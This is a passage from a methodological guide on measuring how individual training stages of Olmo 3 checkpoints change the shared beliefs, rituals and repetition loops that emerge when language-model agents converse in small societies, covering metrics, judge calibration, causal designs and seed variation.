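The last check is to convert every prompt to tokens and back before running a model, to confirm that it receives the intended text. This catches errors that are invisible on screen. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used this check on every prompt. It also found that even different sizes of one model family came with different templates.

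### Keeping reasoning private

In the main comparison, the software should remove a Think model's reasoning before adding its message to the transcript, so that agents see only what the others post. Shared reasoning would fill the context quickly and let agents read one another's reasoning, which is not possible with the other checkpoints. Researchers can still save the reasoning and search it later, for instance to see whether an agent planned to introduce a ritual.

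Private reasoning still gives Think models extra computation on every turn. A second run can remove this advantage by inserting an empty reasoning block, which makes the model answer directly. Karouzos and colleagues did this with the three Think checkpoints. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the answers did not become more varied. This suggests that the reasoning step did not cause the similarity, though an empty block is an unusual input for the model and could change a long conversation in other ways.

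### Telling culture from breakdown

Base models left to talk to each other often start repeating themselves. Maiti and colleagues connected two of them, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, with no instructions or template, and let them alternate for 25 turns. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models ended up repeating the same or similar text. One conversation became a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, such as the grocery store and the auto parts store, all described with the same sentence structure. Each model received only the other's latest output, at most 50 new tokens, so agents that receive the full transcript and clear instructions should repeat themselves less.

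A loop like this could be mistaken for a chant. Maiti and colleagues detected loops automatically by measuring the distance between the embeddings of successive messages. If the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row, they marked the conversation as converged. They chose the cutoff by comparing its results with conversations they had labeled by hand.

For cultural content, that rule is too broad, because agents who discuss one doctrine in fresh words will also produce similar embeddings. Two separate screens work better:

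- **Verbatim loops.** Flag a conversation when three messages in a row each share at least 80 percent of their five-word sequences with an earlier message. Record where the loop begins.
- **Coherence.** Have a reader or a judge model decide whether each message is readable and responds to something in the conversation. Whether it is sensible or true doesn't matter, since a prayer to a lobster can be coherent.

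Researchers should count loops instead of just deleting them, because finished models loop too. Ko and Geiping measured how much each message's wording overlapped with the previous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 as the conversations went on. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up thanking and praising each other in nearly identical messages. Deleting that conversation would remove the kind of habit that researchers study agent societies to find.

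Results should be reported both with and without the screened-out runs. Suppose 70 of 100 base-model runs break down, and agents share an invented tenet in 6 of the other 30. After SFT, only 5 of 100 runs break down, and agents share a tenet in 19 of the other 95. The rate across all runs rises from 6 to 19 percent, but the rate among coherent runs is 20 percent at both stages. SFT has made coherent conversation more common, with no sign that it made coherent agents more likely to share a tenet. The comparison among coherent runs could still mislead, because the 30 base-model runs that stayed coherent may be unusual.

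### Measuring what the agents share

The **rate of a theme** is the share of runs at a checkpoint that show it. The researcher first defines the theme, such as "a member presents an invented rule or belief as the group's own", then counts a run if at least three of the four agents affirm the same rule or belief.

**Spread of a new term.** To separate copied phrases from those that agents reach independently, list each phrase that an agent introduces and that was not in the prompts or an everyday vocabulary list, whether or not anyone repeats it. Then compute:

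spread = share of agents that use the phrase after seeing it − share that use it without seeing it

The second share comes from other runs of the same checkpoint with the same opening, in which nobody introduced the phrase. If 60 percent of agents say "the quiet hour" after reading it and 25 percent say it without having read it, the spread is 35 points.

**Effective number of distinct outputs.** The Vendi score estimates how many really different texts a set of *K* texts contains. Karouzos and colleagues calculated it from 16 answers to each prompt. The steps are to turn each text into an embedding, fill a *K* by *K* table with the similarity of every pair, divide the table by *K*, and find its eigenvalues, which here add up to 1. With λ for each eigenvalue:

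Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Sixteen identical texts score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. Two equal groups of texts, identical within each group and unrelated between them, score 2. A low score for the closing messages of 16 runs from the same opening means that the society ends in much the same way each time, and a low score for the agents' messages within one run means that the agents have come to sound alike. The number of texts, *K*, must be the same at every checkpoint, because more texts allow a higher score.

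Counting distinct words can't replace this measure. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the final Think model used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning.

The **compression ratio** of a conversation, its size divided by its compressed size, measures repetition because compression programs store repeated text only once. A reader of the LessWrong post calculated it for the post's published conversations, many of which came from OLMo checkpoints. Most large commercial models scored between 9 and 13. Four files from step 1,000 of Olmo 3 32B's Think SFT ranged from 17 to 54, so a single file would be a poor measure of a checkpoint, although the settings may have differed between those files. The ratio also depends on how much text a file contains and how it is laid out, so it is better to remove names and formatting, cut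 all conversations to the same length, and compress each one separately.

### Measuring where conversations end up

Ko and Geiping's June 2026 study provides measures for attractor states. In the main comparison, pairs drawn from seven finished models debated 20 controversial topics, such as free college and zoos, for 20 turns each. One agent had instructions to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Both agents ran on the same model in self-interaction and on different models in mixed conversations.

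The researchers turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for the message's topic, so that a debate about zoos would not look distinctive just because it mentioned animals. The endpoint is the embedding of an agent's last message. Conversations from different models started close together and moved apart, with each model's conversations tending toward their own region.

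The supporter and opposer roles might have caused the separation, so Ko and Geiping repeated the self-interactions with two neutral "discussants", and the models still separated. For some models, they also repeated the debates with three random seeds, which determine the randomness in sampling, and the endpoints fell in similar regions. The results were much the same with a different embedding model. A study of checkpoints needs all three controls.

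The paper's separation score is less convincing. For each model, it divides the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the model's own spread, the average squared distance of its endpoints from their center. The paper treats any score above 1 as separation. But the first distance always includes the model's own spread, so the score can't fall below 1, and two identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models in the table scored between 1.5 and 1.9.

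A clustering test in the same paper gives better evidence. Endpoints grouped weakly by model and not by topic, and randomly shuffling the labels almost never produced grouping as strong. The models therefore seem to have different endpoints, but with considerable overlap. To compare two checkpoints, a researcher can measure the distance between their average endpoints, then repeat the measurement after shuffling the checkpoint labels within each opening.

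Pair contraction measures whether two models end up closer together after talking to each other. Let *s*(A) be A's endpoint in self-interaction, *m*(A) its endpoint when it talks to B, and *d* the distance between two endpoints:

contraction = 1 − *d*(*m*(A), *m*(B)) / *d*(*s*(A), *s*(B))

Contraction of 0 percent means that the two models ended as far apart as they did in self-interaction, and 100 percent means that they ended at the same point. The average over 17 pairings was 23.6 percent. The pairing of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano reached 68.0 percent, while that of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash was slightly below zero. Contraction has to be calculated for each topic before averaging, because averaging the endpoints first made it appear to be 44.0 percent.

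### Checking the judge

People can't read every message, so a language model usually has to label them. Ko and Geiping used GPT-OSS-20B to score traits such as flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. When embeddings show that two models ended in different places, scores like these show what the difference was. Claude Haiku, for example, talked about the conversation far more than any other model.

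A judge that makes different errors at different stages can make behavior seem to change between stages when it hasn't. Suppose 30 percent of runs contain a ritual both before and after SFT, and the judge catches 60 percent of these in the base model's untidy text but 90 percent in the SFT model's clean text. Even with no false alarms, the reported rates will be 18 percent before SFT and 27 percent after.

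To check for this, two people should label a sample from every checkpoint without knowing which one it came from. Comparing their labels with each other shows whether the definition is clear enough. Comparing the judge with the labels they agree on gives its hit rate and its false-alarm rate at each stage, which can correct the result:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

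If the theme is rare, the sample should contain equal numbers of messages that the judge did and did not flag, with the results weighted afterward by how common each verdict was overall. As a judge of warmth or quality, GPT-4.1 might favor the style that Olmo 3's Instruct models learned from DPO, because it judged some of their preference pairs.

### Swapping one agent's checkpoint

If a tenet appears in DPO societies but not in SFT societies, DPO may have made agents more likely to invent tenets or more likely to repeat them. Putting one DPO agent among three SFT agents helps to tell these apart. If the DPO agent introduces a tenet and the others repeat it, the SFT agents were already willing to repeat one but lacked an agent to introduce it. If they ignore its tenets, the researcher should try the reverse, with one SFT agent among three DPO agents. If the SFT agent still doesn't repeat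 the tenets, that suggests DPO also made agents more likely to repeat them.

If some agents introduce a tenet too rarely for this to work, the researcher can insert the same message into every society, for instance as the fifth post, and count how many agents later repeat its idea. This tests copying directly, since every checkpoint receives the same message. All agents in these tests should use the plain-text format, and the swapped agent should take each position in the speaking order equally often.

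Ko and Geiping's measure of pull shows how far one agent moves toward another's usual endpoint:

pull on A = [(*m*(A) − *s*(A)) · (*s*(B) − *s*(A))] / *d*(*s*(A), *s*(B))²

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings and adds the results. A value of 0 means A ended no closer to B's endpoint along the line between them, and 1 means A moved all the way there. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation the way Haiku does, so influence between agents can be very one-sided.

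This formula can indicate pull where there was none. If A's self-interaction happened to end unusually far from B, a new run of A would probably end closer to B by chance, and that shift would be counted as influence. The problem is worse for neighboring checkpoints, whose endpoints may already be close together. As a baseline, the researcher can replace *m*(A) with the endpoint of a second self-interaction of A and subtract the result from the original value.

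### A complete protocol

The following design fits the 7B Instruct lineage of Olmo 3.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The ends of pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and RLVR |
| Society | Four agents, called Member 1 to Member 4, with no roles |
| Instructions | The text is a forum with four members, who may discuss anything |
| Openings | Ten everyday questions, such as what newcomers should know or how to fix a bicycle, with no mention of religion or AI |
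| Conversation | 40 messages in rotation, each at most 120 tokens |
| Memory | The full transcript, without private notes |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 |
| Main measure | Share of runs in which at least three agents affirm the same invented rule or belief |

The messages use at most 4,800 tokens, which leaves room for names and instructions even at the earliest checkpoint. The researcher runs 20 pilots on each of the pretraining, Instruct SFT and RLVR checkpoints, with separate openings. If more than half of the pretraining pilots break down, the researcher adds the same two sample conversations, on dull subjects, to the plain-text prompt at every checkpoint. The researcher makes no changes after that.

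Each condition then gets ten runs per opening, or 100 in all, though the number needed depends on the size of the stage effect.

| Part | Conditions | Runs | Maximum generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text transcript | 7 checkpoints | 700 | 3.36 million |
| Chat template, without reasoning | 4 checkpoints, from Think SFT onward | 400 | 1.92 million |
| Chat template, with private reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens per message | Think SFT | 100 | 8.67 million |
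| Lone agent | 7 checkpoints | 700 | 3.36 million |
| One swapped agent | 3 neighboring pairs from Think SFT to RLVR, in both directions | 600 | 2.88 million |
| Temperature 1.0 | Long-context extension and RLVR | 200 | 0.96 million |
| Total | | 2,700 | 21.15 million |

The lone agent writes all 40 messages under a single name. For scoring, the software assigns those messages in rotation to four imaginary members, so the main measure works the same way as it does for the society. If the lone agent produces shared tenets as often as the society does, interaction was not needed to produce them.

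A single data-center GPU running many conversations at once should generate this much text with a 7B model in hours. Checking the judge may well take longer. If two people each read 40 five-message excerpts from every checkpoint, each would read up to 126,000 words, which would take about nine hours.

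## Estimating what a stage changed

The researcher scores each run of the protocol 1 if the agents came to share an invented belief and 0 if they did not. The stage effect is then a subtraction of averages:

stage effect = mean outcome after the stage − mean outcome before it

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) apply the same subtraction to the opinions of single models. They asked models about topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They call the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage its drift magnitude. They also measured drift time, the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before a stance's probability gets close to its highest or lowest value. Measuring drift time requires checkpoints from within the stage.

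Along one lineage, the stage effects always add up to the total change. If the rate of shared beliefs goes from 5 percent to 15, then 45, then 40, the effects are +10, +30 and −5 points, and the total is +35. The same stage can still have a different effect in another place, so the sum doesn't show that each stage contributes a fixed amount.

### A stage is a bundle

Each stage combines a training method, a dataset and a starting point. The stage effect belongs to the whole combination.

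An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows that a stage's effect depends on its training method as well as its data. A development version of the 7B Think SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on responses from Qwen 3 32B lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one from a much smaller Qwen model, instead raised it to 72.9.

Methods can also have different effects when the whole dataset is the same. Bhatia and colleagues applied three preference-tuning methods to the same preference pairs. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO, 0.01 with DPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The methods differed less on abortion, where the increases ranged from 0.05 to 0.11.

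*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about starting points and order. The researchers trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and varied the share of examples that matched each group. Some models received only SFT, while others then received DPO, GRPO (the reinforcement learning method on which Olmo 3's is based), or both in either order.

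Most sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came after DPO and stronger when DPO came after GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives the same answer each time it attempts a question. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it has little to learn from after DPO.

They also started from eleven SFT checkpoints whose leanings ranged from almost always Republican to almost always Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset could bring any of them to an even split, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they began. Anyone who tested that DPO stage on a neutral model would see almost no effect and might conclude that it made models neutral.

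These results are weaker evidence about values than they seem. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the models' leanings usually reversed too, so the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. Training order and starting point still affected the results, whatever the models learned.

Measuring how two stages interact requires four models: one with both stages, one with neither, and one with each stage alone. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a set from a 7B Think SFT checkpoint.

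| | GPQA | AIME 2025 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.8 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 48.6 | 62.7 | 72.7 |
| SFT, RLVR | 42.7 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 50.2 | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| Effect of RLVR without DPO | −3.1 | +4.8 | +1.8 |
| Effect of RLVR after DPO | +1.6 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Interaction (second effect minus first) | +4.7 | −3.3 | −0.4 |

On GPQA, RLVR appears to hurt a model that skipped DPO and help one that had it. On AIME, RLVR helps both models, but more so the one that skipped DPO. Neither pattern shows in the average. But each row comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance. Ai2 also removed the RLVR problems that were too easy for that run's starting model, so the two RLVR stages used slightly different data.

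For an agent society, the equivalent experiment would need an Instruct model that went straight from SFT to RLVR. Without one, a researcher can say, for example, that RLVR raised the rate of a ritual by 10 points after this SFT and this DPO, but not that RLVR raises it by 10 points in general.

### Using parallel lineages

Olmo 3's lineages provide some of the missing comparisons. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but with different data. Comparing their changes at the same stage is called a difference-in-differences:

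difference-in-differences = (Instruct DPO − Instruct SFT) − (Think DPO − Think SFT)

Suppose agents form a shared creed in 3 of 20 Instruct societies before DPO and 9 of 20 after, while the Think societies go from 2 of 20 to 4 of 20. The proportions rise by 0.30 and 0.10, so the difference-in-differences is 0.20, which estimates how much of the Instruct change was particular to that lineage. Subtracting the Think change removes anything that DPO does equally in both lineages, such as an effect of the training code.

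*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this method for training checkpoints. To estimate how much training on a passage improved Pythia's ability to predict it, the paper compares the change for passages in a training batch with the change for passages the model never trained on.

The main assumption is parallel trends. In Lesci and colleagues' study, this means that the two sets of passages would have changed by the same amount if the model had trained on neither. For Olmo 3, it means that Think and Instruct would have changed equally if their DPO data had been the same. The assumption can fail if one lineage has no room to change. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed less variety from Think's answers than from Instruct's, which they attribute to Think SFT having already removed most of it. Whether two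 changes are equal also depends on the scale. Rises from 1 to 2 percent and from 40 to 80 percent are equal as ratios but not in percentage points, so the researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

The second assumption, no anticipation, is that a stage's data had no effect before the stage began. This is questionable for Olmo 3. Ai2 took most of its DPO prompts from the Instruct SFT dataset, so the Instruct model had already been trained on many of them when DPO started.

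The two lineages are not independent repetitions either, because Instruct SFT begins from Think SFT. An accident in the Think SFT run could carry over to both, so a ritual that appears in both Think and Instruct is weaker confirmation than one that appears in two models with separate histories.

The RL-Zero models can test only whether reinforcement learning produces a ritual without SFT or DPO. If no ritual appears, RLVR might still produce one in a model that has already been through those stages. RL-Zero also uses fewer prompts than Instruct RLVR, so subtracting its effect from that of Instruct RLVR would not separate the influence of the starting point from that of the data.

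### What "introduced" can mean

"DPO introduced the creed" could describe any of four findings, and each needs its own test.

**The content is new.** On this reading, agents running on the earlier checkpoint would practically never produce the creed. The test is heavy sampling, which means running the earlier checkpoint far more often than the main comparison requires. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing the creed at least once in *n* runs is:

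1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of runs produce a creed, 300 runs have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. If *n* runs produce none, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. Sampling can therefore show that something is rare, but not that it is impossible. The researcher also has to define the content broadly enough, since almost any exact sentence will be new.

Even when a stage changes behavior dramatically, it can be hard to tell whether it taught a new ability or a new use of an existing one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Before SFT, none of 1,000 reasoning traces were in Greek, which puts the rate below about 0.3 percent. Afterward, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98 percent of the time. But the original models could already answer questions asked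 in Greek, so SFT probably taught them to reason in Greek rather than to understand it.

**The content is more frequent.** In this case, the earlier checkpoint could already produce the creed but seldom did. Karouzos and colleagues' results on school mathematics follow this pattern. The Olmo 3 base model was right in 56 percent of attempts and the final Think model in 93 percent, but with 16 attempts per problem, both solved between 94 and 97 percent of the problems at least once. A correct number is easier to reach in 16 attempts than a creed that several agents have to accept, so testing a society this way would take many more runs.

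A second test avoids waiting for a rare event. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text that another model wrote. The researcher takes creed messages from the DPO societies and measures how probable they are for the SFT checkpoint. The comparison needs control messages from the same DPO societies, with the same opening, length and position in the conversation but no creed. Otherwise, a general change in style could look like a change in belief. With *L* as the average log-probability per token:

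gain = [*L*(creed, after) − *L*(creed, before)] − [*L*(control, after) − *L*(control, before)]

This calculation follows Lesci and colleagues but uses creed messages instead of training passages. Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −2.10 to −1.75 for creed messages and from −2.00 to −1.75 for controls. The creed messages then gain 0.10 more per token than the controls. For 50-token messages, this means a creed message was about 150 times less likely than a control before DPO and equally likely after it. In this case, the SFT model could already produce the creed but was unlikely to. A much larger gap before DPO would support the claim that the content was new.

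An earlier checkpoint may produce the same ideas as a later one but fail to get them across because its messages run too long or its turns are broken. Researchers can test this by correcting the format without any training, for example by putting sample conversations in the prompt or giving the agent a half-written message to complete. If the two checkpoints then produce creeds equally often, the stage mainly taught the format.

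In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, 24 percent of the model's answers after SFT lacked the final line that the prompt asked for. RLVR cut this share to 2.5 percent, while training with random rewards left it about the same. A researcher who read only the final line would have seen a large improvement from RLVR even if the underlying answers hadn't changed.

A stage may seem to introduce content that it only stopped suppressing. For example, the creed might be common at the end of pretraining, vanish after SFT and return after DPO. If the DPO checkpoint were compared only with its parent, the SFT checkpoint, DPO would seem to have introduced the creed. The first test is therefore to measure the creed's rate in checkpoints before the parent. If the rate fell and then rose, the next question is whether the SFT model still carried the tendency or DPO taught it again from scratch.

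One way to test whether later training removed a tendency is to see how easily the tendency comes back. Liu and colleagues took models that had ended up favoring one group's answers and trained them briefly on the other group's. In their three-stage sequences with Llama 3.1 8B, models that had leaned Republican before becoming Democratic switched back on 83 percent of the relevant answers, while models that had started neutral before becoming Democratic switched on only 41 percent. With the parties reversed, the figures were 62 and 44 percent. The old preference apparently left something behind that made it easier to relearn.

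That evidence is mixed, because the two-stage sequences showed little or no such difference. Instructing models whose preference had reversed to give the other group's answer also changed very few of their answers. So a researcher who asks SFT agents to invent a creed and gets none can't rule out suppression. A better test is to train the SFT checkpoint on a few creed messages and see whether it learns them faster than equally unusual messages on another subject.

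### A worked example

Return to the Instruct societies, with a shared creed in 3 of 20 after SFT and 9 of 20 after DPO. The rates are 0.15 and 0.45, so the stage effect is 0.30. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if the researcher ran 20 new societies on each checkpoint, is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.137

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.03 to 0.57. It excludes zero, which is some evidence that the two released checkpoints differ in this setting. But the result is borderline, since Fisher's exact test, a more conservative method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.08. With 100 societies per checkpoint and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.18 and 0.42, leaving little doubt that the checkpoints differ.

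But that interval describes two particular files of weights. If Ai2 repeated SFT and DPO with the same data and settings but in a different random order, it would get two slightly different models, and their creed rates might differ as well. Suppose that this retraining variation has a standard deviation of 0.10 at each checkpoint, independent of the other. Its variance, 0.10² for each, goes into the same sum:

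√(0.137² + 0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.197

The interval is now about −0.09 to 0.69. The released checkpoints probably differ, but the experiment hasn't shown that using the DPO recipe again would raise the rate. The standard deviation of 0.10 is an assumption, but in this example any value above about 0.05 would bring zero into the interval.

The difference-in-differences of 0.20 is even less certain because it combines the noise of four checkpoints. Before counting any variation from retraining, its interval is already about −0.15 to 0.55.

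### Agents, societies and training runs

Each society in the example has four agents and 40 messages, so 20 societies contain 80 agents and 800 messages. They provide only 20 observations, because the agents in a society read the same transcript and each message responds to earlier ones. Once two agents have accepted a tenet, the other two are no longer independent tests of whether a model invents tenets.

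The table below shows how much this choice matters. Every row uses assumed rates of 0.15 and 0.45, and the last three also include the retraining variation of 0.10.

| What the researcher counts at each stage | 95% interval for the stage effect |
|---|---|
| 800 messages as independent | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| 80 agents as independent | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 20 societies, for the released checkpoints only | 0.03 to 0.57 |
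| 20 societies from one training run | −0.09 to 0.69 |
| 100 societies from one training run | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| 100 societies, 20 from each of five training runs | 0.13 to 0.47 |

The last two rows use the same number of simulations. Running more societies on one pair of checkpoints gives a better estimate of how that pair behaves, but not of how another pair would. Even with unlimited simulations of one pair, the interval could not shrink below 0.28 on either side. Spreading the same 100 societies over five training runs reduces both kinds of uncertainty.

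*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for BERT, an early language model from Google. It distinguishes conclusions about an artifact, meaning one set of weights, from conclusions about the procedure that created it. To make conclusions about the procedure possible, the researchers trained 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their seed, the number that controls the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

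### How much training runs vary

Nobody has measured how much retraining changes the beliefs of an agent society, so estimates have to come from single models. Two collections of small models show that the average score is usually steadier than the individual answers.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia suite to ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across most seeds. On individual questions, however, the models agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten largest models were also outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss. If societies behave similarly, the rate of creeds could be stable from one training run to the next while their content changes. A claim that pretraining produces creeds would then need fewer runs than a claim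 that it produces creeds about lobsters.

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 different pretraining datasets with three seeds each. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some datasets. Training with several seeds let them judge whether a difference between datasets was larger than chance alone would produce. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that small models' behavior on individual prompts depended more on the particular pretraining run than on the pretraining data.

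Later stages add their own variation. Liu and colleagues ran each sequence with three seeds, always from the same base models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and sequence. It was lowest for SFT followed by DPO. GRPO tended to vary more on two of the three models, perhaps because it trains on answers the model generates at random. The 0.10 in the worked example is therefore somewhat high by this standard, although a small difference between models might grow over a long conversation.

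Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing training datasets before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. But all three runs reasoned in Greek. A study therefore has to estimate retraining variation separately for each outcome it measures. For example, a tendency to thank other agents might be stable across seeds even if the formation of a creed is not.

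### Planning repeated training

The number of training runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 percent significance level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

runs per stage ≥ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

In the worked example, σ has to include retraining variation and the noise from having only 20 societies per run, which together come to about 0.14. Detecting an effect of 0.30 then takes five training runs per stage, and detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 18. These are minimums, because the estimate of σ is uncertain with so few runs.

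Pairing can reduce the number. Sellam and colleagues describe a paired design, in which the researcher compares each retrained model with its own parent and averages the differences. If one SFT run happens to make agents favor creeds unusually often, its DPO descendant will probably favor them too, and the subtraction cancels part of that accident. The worked example left out this effect because it treated the variation at the two checkpoints as independent.

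Sellam and colleagues also provide a method for calculating the interval, called the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly resamples the training runs and the test questions separately, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the average difference. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty from both the runs and the questions. For agent societies, the opening prompts replace the test questions, and all the messages from one society stay together.

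Most researchers can't afford to repeat the whole training process. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32B Think model at about $2.75 million, most of it for pretraining. Researchers could realistically keep the released Instruct SFT checkpoint and repeat DPO from it five times. With 20 societies on each new DPO model, 100 on the SFT checkpoint, and the same rates and variation as before, the interval would be about 0.15 to 0.45.

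That would be good evidence about what this DPO recipe does to this SFT model, but not about what it would do after a different SFT or pretraining run. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states the same limit for an experiment that varied the seed of the last stage from one shared starting point. The new DPO models should also go through the same selection as the official one. Ai2 tried several learning rates and kept the checkpoint it liked best, so five runs at a single learning rate could vary less than five repetitions of Ai2's full procedure.

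## Comparing with tests on interacting agents

Published studies that compare training stages using interacting agents are much smaller than the designs above. The study closest to an agent society, from February 2026, used two agents and five conversations per checkpoint. It used Olmo models, so anyone who runs the protocol can compare their first results with its findings, though five conversations per checkpoint may be too few to support all of them.

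### Two copies of Olmo

A researcher in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, connected two copies of the same model and let them talk for 30 turns. Both copies had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The five openings were invitations to talk freely, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The researcher first tested finished commercial models, and each tended to end its conversations in its own way. To see where such endings come from, the researcher then repeated the test on checkpoints of the 32B Olmo models.

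| Checkpoint | What the conversations were like |
|---|---|
| Think SFT, step 1,000 | Repeated bullet points about safety policy, then growing chains of postscripts offering help |
| Think SFT, step 6,000 | All five conversations locked into a two-turn loop, repeated word for word |
| Instruct SFT | Empty assistant phrases in a loop |
| Instruct DPO | A web-programming tutorial, a fantasy story with an advancing plot, ideas for a festival about artificial general intelligence |
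| Think RL, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing, bioluminescent squid |
| Think RL, step 2,300 | Four of five conversations ended in meditative stillness, with messages such as "Just being. Together." |

These rows come from two model lineages. The change from SFT to DPO is from Instruct, while the numbered steps are from Think. Step 2,300 must belong to Olmo 3.1, because the original Olmo 3 run stopped at step 750. The test therefore suggests that DPO replaced loops with varied topics in Instruct, and that something late in reinforcement learning replaced varied topics with stillness in Think.

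Five conversations at each checkpoint are enough to detect only large effects. Even if none of the five conversations at step 500 had ended in stillness, the rise to four of five at step 2,300 would have a p-value of 0.048 on Fisher's exact test. The true rate at step 2,300 could be from 28 to 99 percent. The write-up doesn't define stillness, so another reader might count the conversations differently.

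The five openings are another weakness, since they all mean roughly the same thing, and one commenter thought they had a hippie-ish tone that might encourage spiritual talk. Every checkpoint received the same openings, so they can't explain the differences by themselves. But perhaps only the late RL model takes an invitation to explore freely as a cue to meditate. If so, the stillness would disappear when the conversation opened with a practical question, such as how to repair a bicycle.

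The system prompt may also have encouraged the SFT loops. It tells both copies to be helpful assistants, so each offers help to a partner that needs none and gets the same offer back. In a variation with xAI's model Grok, the researcher told one copy to act as a user. The conversation then stayed on spreadsheets, fantasy football and video games, although it became increasingly frantic. Running the same variation on the Olmo SFT checkpoints would show how much of their looping depends on having two assistants and no user.

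### Whether repetition fell

A commenter calculated compression ratios from the published conversations, which provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of them. A higher ratio means more repetition. These are all the figures for the 32B Think lineage, one per file.

| Checkpoint | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| SFT, step 1,000 | 17.0, 24.2, 42.9, 53.7 |
| SFT, step 3,000 | 28.0, 29.9 |
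| SFT, step 6,000 | 23.3, 35.1, 40.3 |
| SFT, step 9,000 | 34.7, 35.5 |
| SFT, step 10,790 | 20.5, 30.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 |
| RL, step 100 | 15.5 |
| RL, step 400 | 14.6 |
| RL, step 750 | 17.3 |
| Released Olmo 3 32B Think | 17.3 |

Twelve of the thirteen SFT files have a higher ratio than any file from DPO or RL, which supports the claim that repetition fell after SFT. The figures don't support the researcher's description of step 6,000 as the low point of SFT, since its three files fall well within the range of the other SFT files.

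Files from the same step may have been produced with different settings, so the spread among them may not measure noise alone. The dates and times in the file names show one pass through all five SFT checkpoints between 4:19 and 4:46 in the morning, with a new file about every seven minutes, and another between 5:35 and 6:28, with a new file every 8 to 12 minutes. A researcher would have little reason to repeat the whole series with the same settings, and the slower pace also suggests a change, perhaps in the length of the messages. Two of the step 1,000 files are older than either pass and may be trial runs.

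The DPO and RL files came later that morning, and the RL files are 11 to 12 minutes apart, so the second SFT pass is probably the best match for them. In this narrower comparison, the two groups don't overlap, since the six files from that pass average 33.4 with none below 23.3, while the five later files average 16.1 with none above 17.3.

Even so, the noise could be large. The second pass includes two files from step 6,000, made eight minutes apart, with ratios of 23.3 and 40.3. But step 750 and the released model are probably the same weights, and their ratios differ by only 0.01. Either some checkpoints vary much more than others or the settings changed again during the second pass.

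The drop also can't be credited to DPO alone. Ai2 started DPO from an average of two SFT runs, and none of the files comes from that averaged model. If averaging the weights reduced repetition, that would look like an effect of DPO here. OLMo 2 32B provides a more direct comparison. Its ratio also falls, though by less, from 20.4 after SFT to 16.5 after DPO and 15.0 for the finished Instruct model, but there is only one file per stage.

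Compression mostly detects repeated wording. In one conversation, two copies of the finished Olmo 3.1 Instruct model wished each other calm harbors, gentle tides and guiding stars, in slightly different words each time. That text compresses less well than a verbatim loop, but the conversation is just as stuck. The commenter's list also has no file from RL step 2,300, so it can't be used to confirm the shift to stillness.

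### Falling back to the base model

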